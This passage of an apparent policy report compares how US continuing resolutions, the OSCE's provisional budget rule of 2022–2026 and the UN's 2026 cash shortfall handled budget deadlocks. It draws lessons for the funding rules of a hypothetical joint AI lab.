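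Spending is not capped at the lower of last year's budget and the draft budget, so a draft that cuts the programme has no effect until Congress passes it. But under section 110 agencies must take only "the most limited funding action" that keeps a project going, and section 109 bars them from paying out grants quickly at the start of the year if this would restrict Congress's choices in the full budget. When the full budget passes, the spending counts against it, as it does in the EU.

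Section 104 forbids agencies to start or resume anything that had no funding in 2026. Section 102 is stricter for the Defense Department, which may not start producing a new item or speed up production of an existing one. It also defines projects down to single lines in the budget tables, so that nobody can hide a new start inside a broad programme.

A joint lab would need a definition like that. If "research computing" counts as one project, the lab can begin a much larger training run during a deadlock and call it continuation. If each training run counts as a separate project, the lab cannot begin the next one, and expensive chips may sit idle. The rules could let the lab start new runs during a deadlock, but none larger than the largest it has already completed.

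Two smaller clauses protect agency staff and people who receive benefits. Section 112 lets agencies spend faster than the normal rate on salaries if this is necessary to avoid furloughs, but only after they have cut or deferred other administrative costs. Section 111 allows certain benefit payments due at the start of a month to go out for up to 30 days after the law expires, so a covered benefit due on 1 January 2027 can still be paid even if the government shuts down on 12 December. A lab could protect its payroll in the same way at very little cost.

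### Exceptions to last year's level

Continuing spending at the same level disrupts some programmes, so Congress writes exceptions, which officials call anomalies, into each resolution. According to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), these exceptions keep a resolution from being a pure copy of last year's spending.

Several of those in the 2026 text deal with problems that a joint lab would have:

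- NNSA may spend whatever is necessary to prevent the termination of a contract for more electrical power at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and to avoid shutting down two other building projects. The administration must tell Congress within three days each time it uses this permission.
- The Navy may cover cost increases on ships that it ordered in earlier years, up to a fixed sum for each of 20 entries. Together they come to about $2.6 billion.
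- Disaster relief, firefighting and a food programme for mothers and young children get what they need to do their work, not a fixed sum.

The food programme is the most useful model. Its exception guarantees a level of participation, so a rise in food prices or in the number of eligible families does not push anyone out. A lab could similarly define its protected work as a number of guard posts to fill or chip-hours for safety tests, and provide whatever money that requires. A rise in electricity prices would then increase what the members owe without their having voted for it, but a ceiling like the one the Navy's clause sets for each ship could limit the increase.

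Exceptions are subject to political bargaining. The House first passed a plainer version, and the Senate's changes were essential to winning Democratic votes, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026). Some of the changes had little to do with keeping the government open. The law bars transfers of money to the Border Patrol, delays a ban on some hemp products and stops a proposed rule that would have given political appointees more power over federal grants. It also extends trade arrangements with African countries and Haiti for two years. The Senate refused the President $1 billion for a new class of battleship.

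If a joint lab needed a vote for each extension, members might ask for a larger share of contracts for their own industry, or early access to a model, in return for their votes. The lab's founding text can reduce this problem by limiting temporary measures to amounts and dates.

### What repeated extensions cost

Congress now normally begins the financial year with a continuing resolution. It last finished all its annual bills on time for the 1997 financial year. In *My Plan to End Government Shutdowns Forever* (2025), Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, counted 55 resolutions in 14 years, or about four a year. Full-year resolutions, such as those for 2011, 2013 and 2025, need many exceptions. The 2011 resolution had 94 pages of adjustments, even though it did not cover the Defense Department.

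In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how temporary funding under continuing resolutions affected a group of agencies. It found that they delayed hiring and contracts, and repeated a lot of paperwork because they had to split contracts that would normally cover a year into shorter ones. The veterans' health service estimated that a one-month resolution cost it over $1 million in lost productivity at its hospitals and clinics, and over $140,000 in extra work for its central contracting office. The prison service put the extra cost of one delayed construction contract at about $5.4 million.

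These are small amounts for agencies of that size. The Navy's secretary gave a much larger figure in 2017, saying that continuing resolutions had wasted about $4 billion since 2011. The estimate came from an official asking for a regular budget, but it is reasonable to expect higher costs where an organisation buys complex equipment years in advance, and a joint AI lab would be more like the Navy than a hospital in this respect.

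Agencies also adapt to late budgets. In 2022, officials told GAO that they planned their contracts and hiring to avoid the first months of the fiscal year. This reduces waste, but it leaves them about nine months to do a year's business, even when the budget is on time. A lab that expects deadlocks would probably do the same, and the delays would be a problem because the price and performance of chips change so quickly.

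### The deadline of 11 December 2026

The early resolution of 2026 only postponed the budget dispute. By 30 November, Congress had completed none of the 12 spending bills for 2027. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to the IBTimes UK article *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Lawmakers were already discussing another extension.

The White House wants the extension to run to 31 March, with new exceptions that include $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system, more than $20 billion for submarines and $2 billion for NASA's Moon programme. Some Democrats prefer February. Their party takes control of both chambers of Congress in January, and a shorter extension would let them write the full-year bills on their own terms sooner. It would also give them another deadline to bargain over.

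The war with Iran is the main obstacle. Four senators said on 12 November that any short-term package must restrict the use of federal money for the war (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Their demand does not seem to have wide support, and leaders of both parties say they want to keep the government open. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a vote on a package that might also include the annual defence policy bill and a farm bill. He wanted the text ready by that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). On 5 December Representative Joe Courtney said that an extension into March was likely (Defense Daily, *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26*).

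### Bills to make continuation automatic

Many members of Congress want to prevent shutdowns. The leading proposal is the *Prevent Government Shutdowns Act of 2026*, which Lankford and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced in May with 19 other senators, five of them Democrats. If a programme's funding lapsed, the bill would extend it for 14 days at the rate in the latest continuing resolution or, if there had been none that year, in the previous year's budget. The extension would renew automatically every 14 days until Congress passed a budget or another resolution.

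The bill would also make the delay unpleasant for Congress. Members, their staff and the White House budget office could not spend official money on travel, except for one trip back to Washington. Neither chamber could adjourn for more than 23 hours or take up most other business. After 30 days, they could consider cabinet and Supreme Court nominations and extend programmes that were about to expire. Two thirds of a chamber could waive these rules for a week at a time.

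Johnson's Eliminate Shutdowns Act of 2025 has the rolling 14-day periods but none of the penalties. An earlier bill by Senator Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, would have paid the full rate for 120 days, then cut it by 1%, and by another 1% every 90 days after that. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes all of these bills, discusses another formula that adds inflation to last year's level, but does not think this would solve the main problems.

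For a programme that had $120 million last year, a full year under each formula would work out as follows.

| Formula | Amount for the year | What pushes Congress to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Lankford and Hassan | At most $120 million | Limits on travel, recess and other business |
| Johnson | At most $120 million | Nothing |
| Portman | About $118.5 million | Small cuts that grow over time |
| Last year plus inflation of 3% | $123.6 million | Nothing |

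Portman's cuts would have been too small to worry anyone, since a full year of deadlock would have reduced the programme's funding by little more than 1%. They would also have put pressure only on people who wanted to spend more, because anyone who wanted a smaller budget would have gained a little from each cut. In a joint lab whose default budget shrank over time, members who wanted a smaller budget would gain in the same way.

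The Senate rejected Johnson's bill in late September 2025 by 37 votes to 61, short of the 60 it needed to advance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate votes against proposed legislation to prevent government shutdown*. The 43-day lapse began days later. Lankford says an earlier version of his own bill came within three votes of passing. The 2026 version has been on the Senate's calendar since 1 June but has not become law.

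### The objections in Congress and the replies

Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, opposes the Lankford–Hassan bill. A memo for Senate Democrats, *Lankford-Hassan Prevent Government Shutdowns Act of 2026* (2026), gives the reasons: the threat of a shutdown forces members to negotiate, an automatic rule would reward those who prefer to do nothing, and Democrats would lose one of their few ways to pressure President Trump.

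The events of 2025 and 2026 only partly support this second point. In the two long lapses, Democrats did not get what they had asked for. They did better in August 2026, when Republicans wanted to avoid a shutdown before the elections and accepted limits on the Border Patrol and the grants rule. On that evidence, the fear of a lapse helped Democrats more than the lapses did, and an automatic rule would remove both.

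Supporters reply that the pressure falls on the wrong people. Lankford wants to move it from the public to the members of Congress, and several unions agree, including those representing federal workers, pilots and flight attendants. Another supporter argues that the threat of a shutdown makes members vote for bills they have had no chance to read or amend. Several US states already have automatic rules, and their experience is better evidence of whether such rules delay agreement than either side's predictions.

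The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities worries most about how automatic funding would change the President's veto. At present, a President who vetoes a spending bill risks a shutdown and some of the blame for it. With automatic funding, a veto would leave last year's funding level in place, and the think tank gives an example of why a President might want that. For 2026, the administration proposed cutting the departments of Transportation and Housing by more than 34%, but Congress increased their funding by nearly 7%. A President who wanted the cut would have preferred a freeze to the bill that passed.

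The bill's penalties would not do much about this. The limits on Congress's other business would end once it sent its spending bills to the President, but they would return if the President vetoed one. The White House budget office would lose its travel money, but the President would lose nothing. A joint lab may well have a large member that can block a budget alone, and penalties on the board as a whole would not affect that member either.

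The think tank also objects that a mechanical freeze would have no exceptions for urgent needs. *Portman Proposal for Automatic Continuing Resolution Not a Good Solution* made the same point about Portman's bill, noting that a freeze in 2020 would have left out the large increases needed for the census and for veterans' health care. The objection is right for a lapse that begins on 1 October but weaker for one later in the year, because the Lankford–Hassan bill would continue the most recent resolution, probably with most of its exceptions. Had the bill been in force, the power contract at Los Alamos would probably have stayed protected without an agreement by 11 December 2026.

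The most serious objection concerns two clauses that the bill borrows from ordinary continuing resolutions. One bans grants that would limit Congress's later funding decisions, and the other tells agencies to take only the most limited funding action. The clauses are sensible in a resolution that lasts 72 days, because they stop an agency from spending a year's money before Congress has decided how much it should get. In a rule with no end date, however, a President could use them to hold back nearly all of a programme's money and then veto every bill that would restore it. The sponsors could fix this by setting a minimum level of spending as well as a maximum, or by making the two clauses expire after a few months.

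The same danger exists wherever one person divides the money during a deadlock. A joint lab's director should have some freedom to move funds, as the EU's trouble with farm spending in 1980 showed, but a director who dislikes the safety team should not be able to cut off its money in the name of caution. If the founding text tells the lab to spend as little as possible until the members agree, it also needs to set a minimum budget for the work that has to continue.

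## Four years on a provisional budget: the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) already has an automatic rule of the kind the American bills propose, and its regular budget depended on it from 1 January 2022 to 19 March 2026.

The OSCE is a security organisation based in Vienna. Its 57 participating states include the United States, Canada, Russia, Ukraine and the countries of Central Asia. It observes elections, runs field missions from Kosovo to Tajikistan and gives governments a place to negotiate over conflicts. The states take nearly all decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block the budget. A joint AI lab that gave every member a veto would have the same problem.

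### What Regulation 3.04 allows

The OSCE's financial year is the calendar year. The Secretary General, who runs the administration, proposes a budget by 1 October, and the Permanent Council, where the states' representatives meet, is supposed to approve it by 20 December. If there is still no budget when the year begins, Regulation 3.04 of the OSCE's *Financial Regulations* (1996) requires the Council to hold extraordinary meetings to reach an urgent decision. It also allows the Secretary General and the heads of the OSCE's institutions to make commitments and payments up to 25% of the previous budget until 31 March. From April they may use up to one twelfth of it each month until the Council adopts a new budget.

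The last budget before the deadlock was €138,204,100. Regulation 3.04 therefore released about €34.6 million on 1 January and €11.5 million a month from April, which adds up to the full €138.2 million by December.

The rule is simpler than the EU's because one limit covers both commitments and payments, and the new draft budget does not affect it. The advance quarter also helps with bills due in January. From April, however, a manager may want to sign a year's software licence that costs more than the month's twelfth.

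Regulation 3.01 helps a little by letting staff make commitments for the next two years for goods and services that the OSCE needs to keep running, provided that the budget's forecasts include them. But the forecasts attached to the 2021 budget would have covered only the years up to 2023, so on a literal reading this permission had run out by 2024.

Regulation 3.04 has no end date. It also refers to "the previous Budget", which the OSCE took to mean the last budget the Council had adopted. A clause that referred to last year's budget would have caused trouble in January 2023, because the Council had not adopted a budget for 2022. A lab's founding text should therefore refer to the last adopted budget.

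The OSCE's provisional rules let it spend more than they let it bill. If the Council has not approved a budget by 20 December, the Secretary General may bill the states for up to half of the previous budget. The total the OSCE may spend passes that amount in July, and the regulation does not cover the bills for the rest of the year. The states evidently paid more than half in 2024, because the OSCE ended that year with a surplus. A lab whose members are less willing to pay should let its director bill them for as much as the default rule allows it to spend.

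### Who blocked the budget, and why

Late budgets were already normal at the OSCE. From 2002 to 2023, the states adopted only seven budgets before the year began. They adopted the 2021 budget nearly eight months late, on 18 August 2021. According to the OSCE's *Approval of the 2021 Unified Budget* (2021), its figures reflected spending specific to the pandemic year, and nobody should treat them as a baseline for 2022. Regulation 3.04 had no exception for an unusual year, so the 2021 figures became the baseline for more than four years.

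Armenia and Azerbaijan obstructed the 2022 budget, as they had earlier ones, according to Friesendorf and Kartsonaki (2023), in *OSCE Insights 2022*. They disagreed over the OSCE's work on Nagorno-Karabakh, a region over which they had fought several wars. The dispute held up the whole budget, although the bodies involved, the main one being the Minsk Process, had received only €2.3 million in the 2021 budget, or 1.7% of the total.

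Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and refused the 2022 and 2023 budgets. *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Russia's main objection was to the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), which monitors elections and human rights. Several Western governments would not accept cuts to ODIHR even to get a budget for everything else. The freeze suited them on this point, because ODIHR kept its €16.2 million of spending authority while Russia's veto lasted.

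The dispute between Armenia and Azerbaijan stopped being an obstacle in 2025, when the two countries moved towards a settlement and the OSCE's foreign ministers decided on 1 September to close the Minsk Process (OSCE (2026)). Finland, which chaired the OSCE that year, came close to an agreement in September.

At a ministerial meeting in December, the United States called for the organisation to cut at least €15 million by the end of 2026 and threatened to reconsider its participation, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Ministerial Council in Vienna*. The meeting ended without a budget (Liechtenstein, 2025, *Ministerial Council lays bare the OSCE’s mounting challenges and struggle for relevance*).

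Switzerland took over the chairmanship in January 2026. On 19 March all 57 states accepted a budget of €123,081,500, which was €15.1 million, or 10.9%, below the 2021 figure. The United States got almost exactly the cut it had demanded, nine months before the deadline it had set.

### What the freeze lost to inflation

If prices rise at a yearly rate *i*, then after *t* years a frozen budget buys 1/(1+*i*)^*t* of what it bought at the start.

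In *Unified budget proposal Presentation to the Permanent Council* (October 2025), Secretary General Feridun Sinirlioğlu put accumulated inflation in Austria over the years without a budget at 27.4%. This averages about 6.24% a year, compounded over the four years from 2021 to 2025.

| Year | *t* | Share of 2021 buying power | What €138.2 million was worth in 2021 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 94.1% | €130.1 million |
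| 2023 | 2 | 88.6% | €122.4 million |
| 2024 | 3 | 83.4% | €115.3 million |
| 2025 | 4 | 78.5% | €108.5 million |

By 2025 the freeze was costing the OSCE almost €30 million a year in buying power. The loss over the four years totals about €77 million, more than half of one annual budget.

These figures are approximate because prices did not rise evenly and over half of the 2021 budget went to field operations, where prices differ from those in Vienna. Friesendorf and Kartsonaki report that inflation and poor exchange rates had already left the OSCE short of money in 2022, so more of the loss probably came early. Staff absorbed part of the loss because their pay does not automatically rise with prices. Sinirlioğlu complained that some local staff in the field earned 50–60% of what UN staff earned in the same place.

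For 2026, Sinirlioğlu asked for about €161 million, 16.6% more than the 2021 budget, though even that would have bought about 8% less. The states adopted a budget worth only about €96.6 million in 2021 prices, about 30% less than the 2021 budget, without counting inflation after October 2025. Inflation during the freeze accounts for €29.7 million of the drop and the agreed cut for €11.9 million.

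The OSCE lost two and a half times as much from the freeze as from the cut its members negotiated, and no government had to defend the larger loss in public. A joint lab could avoid such a loss by linking its default budget to a price index. Sinirlioğlu supports automatic indexing, which a group of OSCE states had proposed, but amending the Financial Regulations requires the same consensus in the Council as passing a budget. The best time to add an index is therefore before the first deadlock.

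### The €2 million that needed 57 votes

By autumn 2025 the Secretariat, the OSCE's central administration, was heading for a deficit of about €2.1 million. Sinirlioğlu warned that day-to-day work would suffer from November, and that the OSCE would not be able to pay for utilities, energy and basic computer services. On 30 October the Council raised the Secretariat's spending authority by €2,028,500 in Decision 1512, published as the OSCE's *2025 Additional and Revised Provisional Expenditure Authorization for the Secretariat* (2025).

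That is about 1.5% of the yearly budget, yet any state could have blocked it. Sinirlioğlu said the states had agreed similar additions in the previous few years, so the automatic rule already depended on regular votes.

The annex to the decision lists the amounts. Three of the programmes were as follows.

| Programme | 2021 amount, still in force | Authority after transfers and an earlier addition | Forecast spending for 2025 | Gap |
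|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security management | €636,500 | €690,900 | €771,800 | €80,900 |
| Conference and language services | €5,437,500 | €5,881,500 | €6,816,500 | €935,000 |
| Information technology | €4,370,900 | €4,370,900 | €4,860,100 | €489,200 |

Security management, which protects staff and buildings, needed 21% more than in 2021. The Secretariat had planned to cover €54,400 of the difference with transfers. Regulation 3.02 lets the Secretary General transfer up to 10% of a budget line within a main programme, and this transfer already used 8.5%. Transfers above that limit need the Council's approval, as do any transfers between main programmes or between the separate funds for the Secretariat, the institutions and each field mission. The remaining €80,900 was too small to interest most governments, but the Secretariat still needed all of them to agree.

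A lab could run short of guards in the same way, so its director should be able to move money into security and safety work without a vote, even if moving money out of that work requires one.

The extra €2 million came from the OSCE's surplus for 2024. An organisation can have a surplus and still be short of money for some of its work if its rules keep money in budget lines that no longer need it. In 2022 Russia's veto forced the OSCE to close its project office in Ukraine, which had €3.6 million in the 2021 budget, but the frozen budget still included that money. Vacant posts and cautious managers probably added to the surplus. Sinirlioğlu said that some parts of the organisation had 20–30% of their posts vacant.

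Under Regulation 7.07, a surplus goes back to the states as a credit after they accept the year's accounts. They had not yet accepted the accounts for 2022, 2023 or 2024, which helps explain why the cash was still available. The EU states, which pay almost 60% of the budget, agreed to use it but called this a last resort, and Canada criticised the piecemeal approach as "bad financial management practice". A lab's founders could decide in advance that unspent money stays available for named running costs until the members agree a budget, which would be safer than relying on delays in accepting the accounts.

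### What officials did to keep going

In *International Bureaucracies as Constrained Entrepreneurs*, Friesendorf and Patz (2025) used 80 interviews with OSCE officials and national diplomats to study how the organisation coped after 2022. They found that officials behaved like entrepreneurs, looking for ways to sustain core operations and raise money, but that the deadlock between Russia and Ukraine's supporters and the strict consensus rule severely limited them.

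Voluntary contributions were the most visible way around the deadlock. Under the Financial Regulations, the Secretary General and the heads of institutions can accept a contribution that fits an approved programme and the OSCE's policies. The Council has to approve a contribution first only if it could leave the OSCE with a significant liability. The largest example in *How creative diplomacy has averted a collapse of the OSCE* (Liechtenstein, 2023) is the Support Programme for Ukraine, worth €28.7 million over three years from August 2022. It paid for work on mine clearance, hazardous waste, human rights and the rule of law. Russia objected that no consensus decision had approved these projects, but the donors paid for them anyway.

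The programme cost about €9.6 million a year, more than twice the closed office's budget. Friesendorf and Kartsonaki (2025) report in *OSCE Insights* that officials also kept existing activities going and started some new ones in 2024. This was easiest in fields that caused little argument, such as counterterrorism and border management.

Voluntary money did not solve the Secretariat's everyday funding problems, however. Governments were willing to pay for projects in Ukraine while it was running short of money for electricity and interpreters. Voluntary funding also gives donors more say over what the organisation does, and Patz and Friesendorf discuss it in *Resourcing the OSCE* as a possible dilemma for international secretariats. A joint lab might find that one rich member will pay for a training run but no member volunteers to pay for security guards.

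The OSCE's staffing rules limited officials too. The states jointly approve a post table in the budget that lists every job, including the 14 security guards at the office in Dushanbe, Tajikistan. During the freeze, managers could not reorganise jobs freely, even to save money. Sinirlioğlu wanted the states to set the number and level of posts in each part of the organisation and let its head decide where people work. The OSCE's external auditor had raised the same issue in 2021.

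Interviews with officials and diplomats are good evidence of how they worked around the rules, but the people interviewed had some reason to stress their own resourcefulness. A study of one organisation also cannot show how officials would have coped under a different default rule. It does suggest that a lab should write down in advance what its managers may do during a deadlock, because otherwise their freedom will depend on how many members object.

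### The terms of the settlement

The EU states joined the consensus in March 2026 because they thought the budget, although "far from perfect", was better than none. According to their statement in the OSCE's *1558th Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2026), 405 full-time posts were lost. More than 100 of about 2,000 staff had to leave (OSCE, 2026), so many of the abolished posts were probably vacant. The states also allowed the OSCE to use up to €2.9 million of its surplus to pay the one-off costs of shrinking.

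About two fifths of the €15.1 million reduction came from removing the budget lines for the Ukraine office and the Caucasus. The rest of the organisation's budget fell by about 7%. ODIHR's main budget fell by about the same share, so Russia did not get a larger cut to the body it had objected to most.

The new budget moved money to where the OSCE needed it. Conference and language services received 8% more than in 2021. Security management received €677,300, which was 6% more than in 2021 but 12% less than it had expected to spend in 2025. It also gained two posts for staff seconded by governments, so their pay does not come from the OSCE's budget.

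The EU states pointed out that internal oversight, the office that audits the OSCE and investigates fraud, had lost 82% of its operating budget, on top of cuts to its staff. Auditors had already warned that its capacity had reached a critical minimum. Oversight costs little, and governments rarely fight for it in the last days of a negotiation. A lab's safety testing could suffer in the same way, so founders who protect it during a deadlock should also consider setting a minimum for it in the budget that ends the deadlock.

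### Did the rule save the OSCE or prolong the dispute?

The argument that the provisional budget rule saved the OSCE is strongest for 2022 and 2023, when Russia was at war with Ukraine and both had a veto. If the OSCE had needed a unanimous vote to keep paying its staff, it would probably have lost its authority to spend within months. Instead, it kept running missions and observing elections.

If the provisional budget had needed regular renewal, Russia would have had repeated chances to bargain. In December 2022 Russia agreed to extend the mandate of the OSCE's mission to Moldova by only six months, apparently to keep some leverage over the mission. Regulation 3.04 required no such renewals, so a blocking state could not use them to threaten the whole organisation's funding.

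Others can fairly say that the rule let governments put off a decision until the organisation was much weaker. The Council was supposed to hold extraordinary meetings and decide urgently, but states faced no consequences if it did not. As prices rose, the budget bought a little less each year, which suited states that wanted a smaller OSCE. States that wanted to protect ODIHR could refuse a compromise without causing anything to close.

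The timing of the agreement partly supports this criticism. The states came close to a budget only in 2025, when the Secretariat was running out of money. But the Armenian–Azerbaijani dispute was also ending, and by the time the states reached agreement, the United States was threatening to leave. Nobody can say how much each of these mattered. The consensus rule alone does not explain the long delay, because the states still agreed on other matters, such as a new Secretary General in 2024.

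Regulation 3.04 worked well as emergency funding but badly as a budget for four years. Most of the damage came from fixed cash amounts and tight limits on transfers, which a lab's founders can change while keeping automatic continuation. The greater risk for them is that automatic continuation would preserve a cut made in a settlement. If the OSCE had no agreed budget for 2027, Regulation 3.04 would provide a twelfth of €123,081,500 each month, or about €10.3 million. The United States would keep its cut without another vote, and inflation would begin to deepen it.

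## The United Nations: permission to spend without the cash

The OSCE could spend without a budget, and most of its members kept paying. The 193 members of the United Nations, by contrast, agreed a budget for 2026 before the year began, but by July the organisation had almost no cash left to spend under it. The United Nations also has no default rule if its members ever miss the budget deadline.

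### How the General Assembly agrees a budget

Article 17 of the UN Charter gives the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, the power to approve the budget and divide the cost among the members. Article 18 requires a two-thirds majority on budget questions. The Secretary-General drafts the budget, an advisory committee of experts examines it, and all the members negotiate it in the Assembly's Fifth Committee. This regular budget pays for most of the UN's work apart from peacekeeping, which has a separate budget.

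The two-thirds rule does little to protect the states that pay most. The United States owes 22% of the 2026 regular budget, China 20% and Japan 6.9%, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). In 1985 the US Congress voted to hold back part of the American contribution unless the largest payers got more say over the budget. The Assembly responded in December 1986 with resolution 41/213, which kept the Charter's voting rule but asked members to seek the broadest possible agreement. Since then members have normally adopted the budget by consensus.

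Reaching consensus on the UN budget can take until the end of December. The Fifth Committee finished its talks on the 2026 budget on 30 December 2025, according to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The Assembly approved the $3.45 billion budget the same day, leaving one day before the new year.

### What happens on 1 January without a budget

The United Nations' *Financial Regulations and Rules* (2013), which still describes two-year budgets, requires the General Assembly to adopt a budget before the period begins but sets no consequence if it fails to do so. The 1975 edition had the same gap.

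Other regulations suggest that, without a new budget, the UN could owe rent on 1 January under a valid lease and have no permission to pay it. The Assembly's spending authority covers new commitments only during the budget period, so each year's authority ends on 31 December, although the UN has another 12 months to pay for what it received before then. Regulation 2.11 bars spending that existing authority does not cover. But regulation 5.7 lets the Secretary-General sign contracts that run into later years, if they are for continuing activities that the Assembly has approved. The UN also could not bill its members for the new year, because the bills go out only after the Assembly adopts the budget.

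Regulation 2.11 has one exception, for spending under the Assembly's resolution on unforeseen and extraordinary expenses. For many years this resolution has let the Secretary-General commit up to $8 million a year for peace and security without further approval. That is less than one day's spending under the 2026 budget. The Assembly renews the resolution for each budget period, usually together with the budget, so if negotiations broke down completely in December, the UN could be left without both.

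The UN has a more useful arrangement for peacekeeping. When the Security Council starts or expands a mission, the Secretary-General may commit up to $100 million from a standing reserve if the advisory committee agrees. A joint AI lab could copy this for security incidents, with a fixed amount and a small committee that can meet within a day to approve the spending.

The Assembly has so far avoided the problem by negotiating late into December. If it cannot settle everything, it can grant temporary authority to enter into commitments, or it can approve a budget and release only part of the money.

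### The spending cap of 2006

In December 2005, the General Assembly released only part of the UN's $3.79 billion two-year budget for 2006 and 2007, because the United States and other large contributors wanted management reforms. The United Nations reported that Secretary-General Kofi Annan could spend only $950 million at first, "as an exceptional measure", and had to request the rest later. The limit covered six months, pending significant progress on reform, according to UN News' *General Assembly’s budget committee lifts cap on UN spending*.

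The $950 million cap was almost exactly a quarter of the two-year budget, enough for about six months at the usual rate of spending. It therefore set a date on which the money would run out, much like an American continuing resolution, but did not force the UN to spend more slowly. UN News' *Annan alerts General Assembly of July crisis if spending cap not lifted* reports that the UN's controller, Warren Sach, warned that some programmes might face cuts even before July.

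The large payers got little for it. The Group of 77, a bloc that then had 132 developing countries, held more than two thirds of the Assembly's 192 votes. Its members said they wanted reform too, but objected to anything that would weaken their control over the budget. While the cap was in force, the Fifth Committee broke with consensus and passed a text on management reform by 108 votes to 50, with 3 abstentions (United Nations, *Budget Committee Approves Management Reform Text*).

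On 30 June 2006 the Assembly lifted the cap, "narrowly averting financial crisis", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Lifts Spending Cap* (2006). The United States, Japan and Australia dissociated themselves from the decision but did not force a vote, which they would probably have lost. The American ambassador, John Bolton, complained that the only reforms under discussion were "bits and pieces", according to Dawn's *US, Japan at odds with UN assembly* (2006).

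A default rule that applies only when there is no budget would not have helped the UN in 2006, because it had one. If a lab's members can release an agreed budget in parts, the default rule should also apply when they have not decided on the next part by its release date.

### When members do not pay

A state that loses an argument over the UN budget can still refuse to pay its share. The Trump administration paid the UN nothing in 2025 and demanded sweeping reforms in return for continued support, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). Some of the American debt is older and comes from a US law that has capped the country's share of peacekeeping costs at 25% since 1994. The UN now charges it 26.15%, and the unpaid difference adds to the debt every year.

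Contributions are due on 1 January, or 30 days after the bill arrives if that is later. Only 55 states paid their regular contributions in full within the 30 days in 2026, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). By the end of September, 141 had paid in full.

| Date | Unpaid contributions to the regular budget |
|---|---|
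| End of 2024 | $760 million |
| 30 September 2025 | $1.87 billion |
| End of 2025 | $1.57 billion |
| 30 April 2026 | $2.8 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.46 billion |

The total jumps early each year, when new bills go out, so it is fairer to compare the same date in different years. The debt fell by about a fifth between September 2025 and September 2026. Legis1 puts the American share at $1.31 billion, about nine tenths of the total. The United States owed another $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, where all members' unpaid contributions had risen from $3.7 billion to $4.1 billion.

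For most of 2026 it was unclear whether the UN could pay its staff in the autumn. Early in the year Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the cash could run out by July. In May officials put the date at mid-August (United Nations, 2026), and on 1 July the controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said there was no money beyond August (Xinhua, *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix*, 2026). In September the United States paid $725 million and China $641.4 million towards the regular budget, which together came to almost 40% of the year's budget.

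The UN had legal permission to spend $3.45 billion throughout this period, but two governments' payment dates determined whether it could use it.

### Reserves that were too small

The UN's Working Capital Fund exists to cover the gap between sending bills and receiving money. Members pay advances into it in proportion to their contributions. The Secretary-General borrows from the fund when cash is short and repays it as contributions arrive. When a member pays, the UN first credits the money to what that member owes the fund, then to the member's oldest unpaid bill.

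Borrowing from the fund works when members pay a few weeks late, but not when a large member stops paying. The fund held $250 million in 2025, enough for about 26 days at the 2026 rate of spending, while the American share of the 2026 budget is about $760 million. By October 2025 the UN had borrowed the whole fund and expected to start borrowing from its Special Account, a second reserve (United Nations, 2025). After that it had only spare cash from closed international tribunals.

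A lab should therefore measure its reserve against the largest member's yearly contribution as well as against its own monthly costs.

### Returning money that never arrived

Until 2026 another rule made the shortage worse. The UN had to credit any unspent part of its budget against members' next bills, even when it had underspent only because members had not paid. Members in arrears received credits too.

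Suppose a lab has a budget of €100 million every year, and one member owes 22% of it and never pays. The lab receives €78 million in the first year and spends it all, leaving €22 million of its spending authority unused. Under the old UN rule, it has to credit that €22 million to all its members and bill them only €78 million for the second year. It then receives 78% of that bill, or about €61 million.

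| Year | Billed | Received | Left over and credited to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100 million | €78 million | €22 million |
| 2 | €78 million | €60.8 million | €39.2 million |
| 3 | €60.8 million | €47.5 million | €52.5 million |

If the non-paying member owes a share *s* of the budget, the lab receives (1−*s*)^*n* of its budget in year *n*. By the third year it receives less than half, even though every other member pays in full. The UN's decline was slower because the credits took longer to come through and its debtors sometimes paid, but the mechanism was the same. Australia, speaking also for Canada and New Zealand, called it "a downward liquidity spiral" (United Nations' *Amid Record UN Cash-Flow Challenges, Budget Committee Begins Resumed Session* (2026)).

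China replied at the same meeting that stopping the credits would not solve the underlying problem, which was the debt of the largest contributor. This is true, but the credits made the debt more damaging each year. The Fifth Committee put off a decision in March. Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reports that on 30 June the Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns unspent money only if it has the cash. Under that rule the lab in the example would bill €100 million and receive €78 million every year.

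Without the change, the UN would have had to return $420 million from the regular budget (about 12% of the 2026 budget) in January 2027 and $900 million of peacekeeping money that July. Ramanathan said the change had kept the boat from sinking but had not repaired it.

A lab's founding text should define a surplus as cash in the bank and use an indebted member's share of any surplus to reduce its debt. The OSCE's plan to use its 2024 surplus for urgent bills worked because its members had paid that money.

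### The loss of a vote

Article 19 of the Charter takes away a state's vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal the contributions it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can make an exception for a state that cannot pay for reasons beyond its control. Peacekeeping contributions count towards this limit, as well as those to the regular budget.

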